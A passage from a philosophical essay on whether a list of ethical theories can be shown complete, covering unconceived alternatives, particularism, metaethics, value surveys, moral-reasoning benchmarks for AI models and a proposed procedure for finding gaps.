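2. Any theory outside the eleven either falls under one of them or lacks enough maturity, universality or analytical rigour.
3. A theory that falls under another doesn't stand on its own, and one that lacks maturity, universality or rigour doesn't count as mature.
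4. The set is therefore complete.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the second premise needs much more support. Khan and Prithula give only three examples of views they left out: divine command theory, cultural relativism and hedonism. Even if they were right about all three, they would have shown nothing about Confucian ethics, Ross's duties or any other theory they don't mention.

Natural law theory can't absorb divine command theory, as the example of resting on Saturdays showed.

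Cultural relativism can be a claim about what makes moral judgements true. Khan and Prithula could leave out this version because it isn't a theory of right action, but they don't give this reason. Cultural relativism can also be the theory that everyone ought to follow the rules of their own society. This theory wrongly condemns anyone who disobeys a cruel custom, but it applies to everyone and often gives clear verdicts, so it is hard to see why it should fail for lack of universality.

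Hedonism is the view that only pleasure is good in itself. Bentham's utilitarianism, which is on Khan and Prithula's list, adds that we should produce as much pleasure as possible for everyone. Egoistic hedonism adds instead that each of us should pursue our own pleasure. Epicurus taught a version of it around 300 BC, and Sidgwick made it one of his three methods. Khan and Prithula don't mention egoism. It may well be false, but it isn't new or vague, and it doesn't fall under any of their eleven theories.

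Another part of their argument looks like a derivation of their list. They say that ethical reasoning has generally fallen into three categories, consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, but that modern problems require more theories, such as care ethics. If the three categories already covered everything, the added theories would just be new versions of old ones. If care ethics does add something, the three categories weren't exhaustive, and the argument gives no reason to stop at eleven theories.

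The word "mature" makes the claim seem stronger than it is. Khan and Prithula never define it, so they could answer each counterexample by saying that the theory isn't mature enough. Age would favour Confucian ethics over care ethics, and the other obvious definitions don't give them the list they want either:

| Meaning of "mature" | Theory outside the set that seems to pass | Theory in the set that seems to struggle |
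|---|---|---|
| Precise enough to give verdicts | Egoistic hedonism | Existentialist ethics |
| Widely discussed by philosophers | Divine command theory | None |
| Good enough for Khan and Prithula's list | None | None |

Only the last definition guarantees that no mature theory is missing, but only by making the claim of completeness empty, because any eleven theories would be complete if the people who chose them could also decide which theories were mature.

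Khan and Prithula could avoid this by defining "mature" before they look at the candidates. For example, they might call a theory mature if it has its own chapter in at least three of five named textbooks. Other people could then check the claim. Egoism might well qualify, and Khan and Prithula would then have to add it. If they added every theory that passed, their set would contain all the mature theories by this definition, but textbook writers would have decided which theories counted as mature.

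## Whether a list can be shown to be complete

Even a set of every theory in every ethics textbook could lack one that nobody has thought of yet. Some philosophers also doubt that any list of principles could capture all moral reasons. If they are right, nobody can prove that a set of theories is complete, but an evaluator can still look for gaps. Psychologists who study values have some experience doing this.

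### Theories nobody has thought of

When scientists choose a theory, they compare it with the rivals they can think of. The philosopher of science Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that this often isn't enough. His induction from the history of science runs roughly as follows:

1. In many fields, scientists accepted the best theory they could think of.
2. They repeatedly failed to think of very different theories that their evidence supported just as well.
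3. Later scientists thought of such theories and accepted them.
4. Today's scientists are probably in the same position as their predecessors.

In *Conceiving the Inconceivable*, Buonocore, Margoni and Pero (2023) describe the problem as one of timing. When a scientist chooses the most promising theory she knows, she fails to conceive of a valid alternative that scientists will later accept.

One of Stanford's examples is Charles Darwin's theory of heredity. Darwin thought that every part of the body gives off tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and shape the offspring. Stanford argues that Darwin never seriously considered that parent and child might be alike because the same inherited material produced both. The family resemblances Darwin knew about would have supported this explanation equally well.

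The worry is much older than Stanford's book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* quotes Mill, who thought there were probably a thousand possible hypotheses that "our minds are unfitted to conceive". It also quotes the physicist Pierre Duhem, who contrasted physics with geometry, where if one of two contradictory theorems is false, the other must be true. Showing that light isn't a swarm of projectiles doesn't show that it is a wave, because it could be something else. In the same way, an evaluator who refutes four of her five theories hasn't proved the fifth.

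Suppose an evaluator had drawn up her set of theories in 1981. She could have included those of Bentham, Kant, Aristotle, Ross and Rawls, but not the two published the next year in Gilligan's *In a Different Voice* and Scanlon's essay "Contractualism and Utilitarianism". Neither theory depended on a new discovery about what people value, so she already had the evidence for both. People had always looked after children and sick parents, and many already thought it wrong to let one person suffer badly so that many others could enjoy themselves a little.

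Pogge (2007) draws a similar conclusion from the history of moral thought. He thinks future generations will probably accept some moral claims for very good reasons that we don't yet know or understand.

The argument is weaker in some ways for ethics than for science. In Stanford's examples, new theories replaced old ones, but ethical theories seldom replace one another, and plenty of philosophers still defend Aristotle. The history of ethics is therefore weaker evidence that our present theories are false. But a set is still incomplete if it leaves out a theory that deserves a place, even if that theory wouldn't replace any of the others.

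The number of possible theories may also be limited. *New objections to the problem of unconceived alternatives* argues that if the possibilities are limited, pessimists must justify their assumption about how likely it is that scientists still have alternatives to eliminate. A philosopher could similarly argue that an ethical theory can start from only a few things, such as outcomes, acts, character or relationships. On this view, the theories of 1982 were less new than they looked, since Scanlon developed the old idea of a social contract and David Hume had based morality on sympathy in the eighteenth century. This reply works better for broad families than for specific versions, because Scanlon's ban on adding up complaints gave verdicts that earlier contract theories didn't. The reply also requires some way of knowing where the limits are.

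Another difference makes the problem worse in ethics. Baumann (2022), in *Moral underdetermination and a new skeptical challenge*, points out that scientific theories usually cover one domain, and new data may later decide between two that fit everything we know now. Moral theories usually cover every case, including thought experiments nobody has invented yet, so if two of them agree about all cases, no new case can decide between them. A set could therefore contain a theory that gives all the right verdicts and still lack the theory that correctly explains them.

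Parfit thought that non-religious ethics was still at an early stage. At the end of *Reasons and Persons*, he wrote that belief in God had "prevented the free development of moral reasoning", and that many people had studied non-religious ethics systematically only since the 1960s. If so, we should expect the field to change a good deal.

Rosen (2013), in *Non-Religious Ethics?*, doubts this explanation. Most Western Christians have thought that God commands what people can recognise as good by their own reasoning, which is why Catholic thinkers could take so much from Aristotle. Religion therefore needn't have held ethics back, and the subject may be much older than Parfit suggests. But age doesn't guarantee completeness. Two important theories appeared in 1982, when ethics was already over two thousand years old.

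### Reasons that change from case to case

Particularists doubt that a list could be complete for a different reason. In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), Jonathan Dancy argues that we have no reason to expect a finite set of principles to capture every moral reason. His main argument is that the same fact may count in favour of an act in one case and be irrelevant, or even count against it, in another.

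Suppose I have borrowed a book from you, which is normally a reason to give it back to you. If I learn you stole it from the library, Dancy thinks I no longer have any reason to return it to you. We could revise the principle to "return what you borrow unless the lender stole it". But perhaps you stole the book because the government was about to burn the library, in which case I should return it to you after all. We could add another exception, but we can't be sure we would ever reach the last one.

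Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge reply in *Principled Ethics* (2006) that reasons can vary like this and still depend on principles. A utilitarian can accept that having borrowed a book is usually a reason to return it but sometimes isn't, and can explain both cases with one principle, since returning the book does good in some cases and harm in others.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith make another objection in "Ethical Particularism and Patterns" (2000). We learn the word "wrong" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new cases, which would be hard to explain if wrong acts followed no pattern. Dancy could answer that people learn a skill, much as they learn to tell which jokes are funny. This answer explains how someone can judge well without stating a rule, but it doesn't show that no rule exists.

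An evaluator can't easily ignore the dispute, since about a third of the philosophers who answered the PhilPapers survey's question on particularism accepted it or leaned towards it. She could represent particularism by asking an experienced person to judge each case without a theory. But that person couldn't say in advance what would matter in the next case, so the evaluator couldn't check whether the set allowed for it.

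### What a complete list would contain

Which theories a set must include also depends on what makes moral judgements true. Suppose people on a remote island believe that a host must protect a guest even against the host's own children, but no theory in the evaluator's set contains this rule. Whether the set is missing something depends on her metaethics.

Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. In the PhilPapers survey, 62% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards realism, and 26% towards anti-realism. If a realist wants her set to include the true moral theory, the set is complete only if it does. The islanders' rule belongs in it if the rule is part of that theory, even if the last islander died a century ago. A realist could therefore have a complete set without ever being able to find out that she had one.

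Constructivists think that moral principles are correct because people would accept them under suitable conditions, such as Rawls's veil of ignorance. The islanders' rule should be among the options these people consider, but the final set doesn't need it if people behind the veil would reject it. Completeness seems easier to establish on this view because a procedure determines the answer, but the people choosing might overlook an option, as Rawls feared. Constructivists also disagree about the procedure, and Rawls's and Scanlon's procedures may select different principles.

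A relativist's set could be complete if it contained the moral code of every society she wanted to cover. If the island is one of them, she has to include its rule. A theory that nobody has thought of isn't missing, because no society accepts it. She can check by fieldwork whether the set is complete, but it may be out of date within a generation. She also has to decide what counts as a society. If one village on the island rejects the rule, she may need to give the village a separate entry.

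### Acting with an incomplete list

Someone who hedges against moral error can reserve some of her credence for theories nobody has thought of. She can't say how such a theory would score her options. If she has no reason to think it would favour one option over another, its expected contribution is the same for each and doesn't affect the comparison. But this credence can matter when one of the options is irreversible.

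Suppose a government can cut down an ancient forest now or wait ten years and then decide. It has 90% credence in known ethical theories, which slightly favour cutting now. It reserves the other 10% for a theory that philosophers will discover during those ten years, which is equally likely to strongly condemn or strongly favour cutting down the forest.

| Option | Known theories (90%) | New theory against felling (5%) | New theory for felling (5%) | Expected score |
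|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut now | 10 | −50 | 50 | 9.0 |
| Wait ten years | 8 | 0 | 50 | 9.7 |

Without the reserve, the government should cut now, because 10 is more than 8. The reserve makes waiting the better choice, because a government that has waited can leave the forest standing if the new theory condemns the felling. The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the discovery comes in time and that the government acts on it. Stanford's argument suggests that the reserve should be above zero, but doesn't establish whether it should be 1% or 30%.

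Another reply is that missing theories won't matter much if the best theories agree. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *On What Matters, Volumes 1 and 2* contrasts the high hopes at the end of Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* with his later attempt to show that Kantians, contractualists and consequentialists disagree less deeply than people think. Parfit had a strong reason to look for agreement. Rosen quotes his view that if we can't resolve our moral disagreements, we have reason to doubt that there are any true principles.

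Even if three traditions reach the same principles from different starting points, this is limited evidence that a fourth would probably reach them too. Parfit revised the theories before he compared them, and their defenders had read one another's work, so the three didn't reach agreement independently. Agreement can also be mistaken. Rosen points out that people in the ancient world agreed that slavery was justifiable about as widely as we now agree that it is wrong.

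Even if people agreed on which verdicts are right, they could still disagree about why. Baumann argues that if two incompatible moral theories give the same verdicts and are equally believable, we should withhold belief from both. He claims only that this problem would arise if Parfit's project succeeded, not that it does succeed. A realist could answer that one of the theories may still be simpler or explain more. That would be a reason to believe that theory, but not a reason to think that nobody will find a better explanation.

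The easiest claim to defend is that a set is complete so far, by a stated standard. For example, a hospital could say that in March 2026 it searched five named handbooks, consulted twelve specialists and found no other theory that met its published criteria. Other people can check this claim, and it would stay true even if someone published a new theory in April. Ross was similarly cautious about his list of duties.

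A claim about a search has little value if nobody searched properly. Sample suggests in *Stanford's Unconceived Alternatives from the Perspective of Epistemic Obligations* that Stanford's problem can draw attention to scientists' obligations as inquirers. Evaluators have similar obligations, so people can blame the hospital for missing a theory in its own library, though not for missing one that doesn't exist yet.

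### Gap tests for values and moral concerns

A gap test is a procedure that could reveal something missing from a set. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz used one on his list of ten types of human values, which includes power, security, tradition and benevolence. In "Universals in the Content and Structure of Values" (1992), he reported a survey in which people in 20 countries rated how important 56 specific values, such as "social order" and "a varied life", were as guiding principles. He drew a map on which two values were close together if people tended to rate them similarly. Values of the same type should fall in the same region.

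To find out whether he had missed anything, Schwartz invited local researchers to add values important in their own cultures. If a type had been missing, the added values could have formed a new region. Instead, they fell among existing values with similar aims. Schwartz also tested a possible eleventh type, spirituality, and left it out because it didn't have a consistent place on the maps from different countries.

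This is good evidence that the survey hadn't missed a large and widely shared type of value. It is weaker evidence about values that are hard to express in a short phrase, or that exist only in places Schwartz didn't study. The local researchers had also seen his list, which may have influenced what they thought of adding.

Passing the test didn't settle how many types there are. In "Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values" (2012), Schwartz and colleagues divided the same range into 19 values and tested the new list on 6,059 people in ten countries. They think values form a continuum, so the number of entries depends partly on where researchers divide the continuum.

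Moral Foundations Theory originally listed five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In "Moral Foundations Theory: The Pragmatic Validity of Moral Pluralism" (2013), Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues published criteria for recognising a foundation. A candidate should:

- be common in people's judgements of acts that don't affect them personally;
- produce quick emotional reactions;
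- appear in many cultures;
- show signs of being innate;
- have a plausible evolutionary explanation.

They considered liberty as a possible addition. In "Understanding Libertarian Morality" (2012), Ravi Iyer and colleagues had studied 11,994 self-described libertarians. Compared with liberals and conservatives, these libertarians supported individual liberty more and every other moral principle less. The original five concerns had therefore left out what libertarians cared about most. An evaluator could similarly look for gaps by finding people whose judgements her theories explain badly.

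Fairness turned out to combine concerns for equality and proportionality. Suppose two cooks share a $300 bonus, and one worked twice as many hours as the other. Some people would give them $150 each, while others would give $200 to the cook who worked longer and $100 to the other. In "Morality Beyond the WEIRD" (2023), Mohammad Atari and colleagues used data from 25 populations to argue that these two concerns are distinct foundations. Their new questionnaire therefore measures six concerns. Liberty isn't one of them, although Kierans and colleagues include it as a later addition to the theory. Published criteria make it easier to argue about a list, but researchers can still produce different lists.

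Researchers who only ask what to add may also fail to notice that the existing divisions are wrong. *Inductive Ethics* starts from how people group virtues, using a method based on how they generalise. If people learn that robins have a certain brain chemical, they think sparrows are more likely than geese to have it, because robins and sparrows seem more alike. The resulting classification of virtues didn't resemble Moral Foundations Theory and reflected people's thinking more accurately.

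An evaluator of ethical theories can borrow some of these methods, such as inviting specialists in other traditions to add theories and publishing her criteria before she sees their suggestions. Schwartz's map is harder to borrow because it covers what people care about, and an ethical theory also has to determine how much each of those things matters. Scanlon cares about suffering and fairness, as many philosophers do, so a map of values would group him with them and would not show that he refuses to add up many people's small complaints.

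The criteria for moral foundations would also exclude theories that belong in an evaluation set. Rawls's second principle, for example, is surely not innate, and hardly anyone has a quick emotional reaction in favour of it. Failing these criteria may be a good reason to leave it off a list of moral instincts, but not to leave it out of an evaluation set.

### Judging cases without a list of theories

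An evaluator might try to avoid the problem by not listing theories at all. The main part of *MOREBENCH* takes this approach, though a companion test uses five named theories. For each of 1,000 cases, a specialist wrote criteria for good reasoning that were "as theory-neutral as possible" and were supposed to cover all morally relevant considerations without relying on an explicit theory. A second specialist added missing criteria and removed any that assumed a claim many moral philosophers reject. The final set has 23,018 criteria across all the cases.

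In one case, the leader of a Himalayan expedition must decide whether to continue when Alex, the strongest climber, shows early signs of altitude sickness. If the team turns back, it will lose data that could help treat people who are short of oxygen. An answer gains points for weighing Alex's safety against the research, and for noticing that looking after him may burden the others. Utilitarians and Kantians could both accept these criteria, and so could a particularist, since the specialists decided separately what mattered in each case.

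The approach doesn't remove the problem of completeness, because specialists can overlook considerations just as they can overlook theories. Kierans and colleagues warn that such tests can include only the features their designers thought of. They add that many ethical theories specify which features of a situation are relevant. Someone without a theory may therefore not know which features to look for. The second specialist's review was a kind of gap test, but a limited one, since 54.7% of the 53 specialists were from the United States and 17.0% from the United Kingdom.

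The criteria aren't completely neutral either. In the Himalayan case, an answer loses points for claiming that one option is universally correct, so it would be penalized for saying that a leader must never risk a climber's life for research. Removing controversial claims creates a similar bias. No family of ethical theories has majority support among philosophers, so a claim that distinguishes one theory from the others will often be controversial.

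*MOREBENCH* also tested whether the criteria favoured one conclusion. For 30 cases, one group of specialists wrote high-quality arguments for a randomly assigned conclusion, and another group did the same for the opposite conclusion. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, with no statistically significant difference (p = 0.56). This is some evidence that the criteria were fair to both sides on average. But the test couldn't detect considerations missing from the criteria, because an argument on either side gets no points for mentioning them.

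*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* comes closer to testing for gaps. The criteria that three leading AI models wrote for a sample of 100 cases captured 83.6% to 89.0% of the specialists' content. Four much smaller models captured 81.2% to 86.2%.

The study then looked for what each side had missed, using 100 cases where the specialists seemed to have made the most points that the models hadn't. Across comparisons with eleven models, it counted 5,748 points that only the model had made and 2,542 that only the specialists had made. The same specialist point can appear in several comparisons, so the averages are easier to interpret. On average, a model made about 5.2 points per case that the specialists had missed, and missed about 2.3 of theirs.

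Many of the models' additions were not new moral considerations. The largest group, 2,559 points, concerned practical wisdom or the framing of the problem, such as whether an answer connected its reasoning to its conclusion. The totals are much closer if we count only consequences, duties and rights, and the obligations of people's roles, with 1,448 points from the models and 1,330 from the specialists. But some of the models' additions do look important, such as their 50 points about respect for dignity, compared with 4 from the specialists.

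These numbers are approximate, because the study used a measure of text similarity and another AI model to decide which points matched. According to the study, neither method reliably recognises moral differences. Even so, the specialists and the models each found considerations that the other had left out, so neither list was complete. The comparison couldn't reveal anything that both had missed, which is a serious limitation because the models learned from human writing and may share many of the specialists' blind spots.

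### A procedure for finding gaps

Suppose a ministry wants to judge AI policies by utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics. It could test the set in five steps:

1. Name the reference class, such as theories of right action that philosophers have defended in print in six named languages. Otherwise nobody can tell which omissions count.
2. Ask people who didn't choose the set what is missing. They should include specialists in other traditions and people whom the policies will affect.
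3. Add a theory that was held out of the set, and see whether the results change.
4. Publish every theory the ministry considered and excluded, with the reason, so that other people can challenge it.
5. Set a date for repeating the test.

Khan and Prithula's codes can illustrate the third step. For the proposal that the AI industry should regulate itself, the ministry's three theories average +1.33. Adding care ethics lowers the average only to +1.25, so the ministry might think it had missed very little. Adding Rawlsian justice instead lowers it to +0.25, because Rawlsian justice directly opposes the proposal that the other three support. The ministry should therefore try several held-out theories and let an outsider choose them. If none of them changes the results, the set may be adequate for these cases, or the cases may be too easy to reveal a difference.

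The ministry can base its revision date on how often new theories appear. Ross, Rawls, Gilligan, Scanlon and Gauthier all published their theories within the last hundred years, about one every 20 years. If new theories appeared at random at this rate, the chance of at least one in the next ten years would be 1 − e^(−10/20), or about 39%. Over five years, it would be about 22%. This is only a rough guide, because philosophers may take decades to recognise a theory's importance. The ministry should also revise the set early if it starts to judge a new kind of case.

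If the outsiders find nothing missing, how much this proves depends on how good they are at finding gaps. The ministry can test them by removing four well-known theories from a longer list and asking what is missing. If they notice three, their detection rate for such theories is roughly 75%. Let *p* be the probability, before the real test, that the set lacks a theory of this kind, and *d* the chance that the outsiders would notice. If they find nothing, the probability that a theory is missing becomes

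*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

With *p* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.75, this is 0.125 / 0.625, so the probability falls from 50% to 20%. If the missing theory exists only in a language that few of the outsiders read, *d* might be 0.1, and the probability falls only to 47%. If nobody has conceived of the theory, *d* is 0 and the probability stays at 50%. So the test gives no evidence against Stanford's worry, however well the set does.

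Passing the test doesn't show that any theory in the set is true, that the ministry has applied the theories correctly, or that the reference class was good. If the ministry had limited the class to theories in English, the outsiders might correctly report that nothing was missing, even if the best objection to its policy was in an untranslated book.
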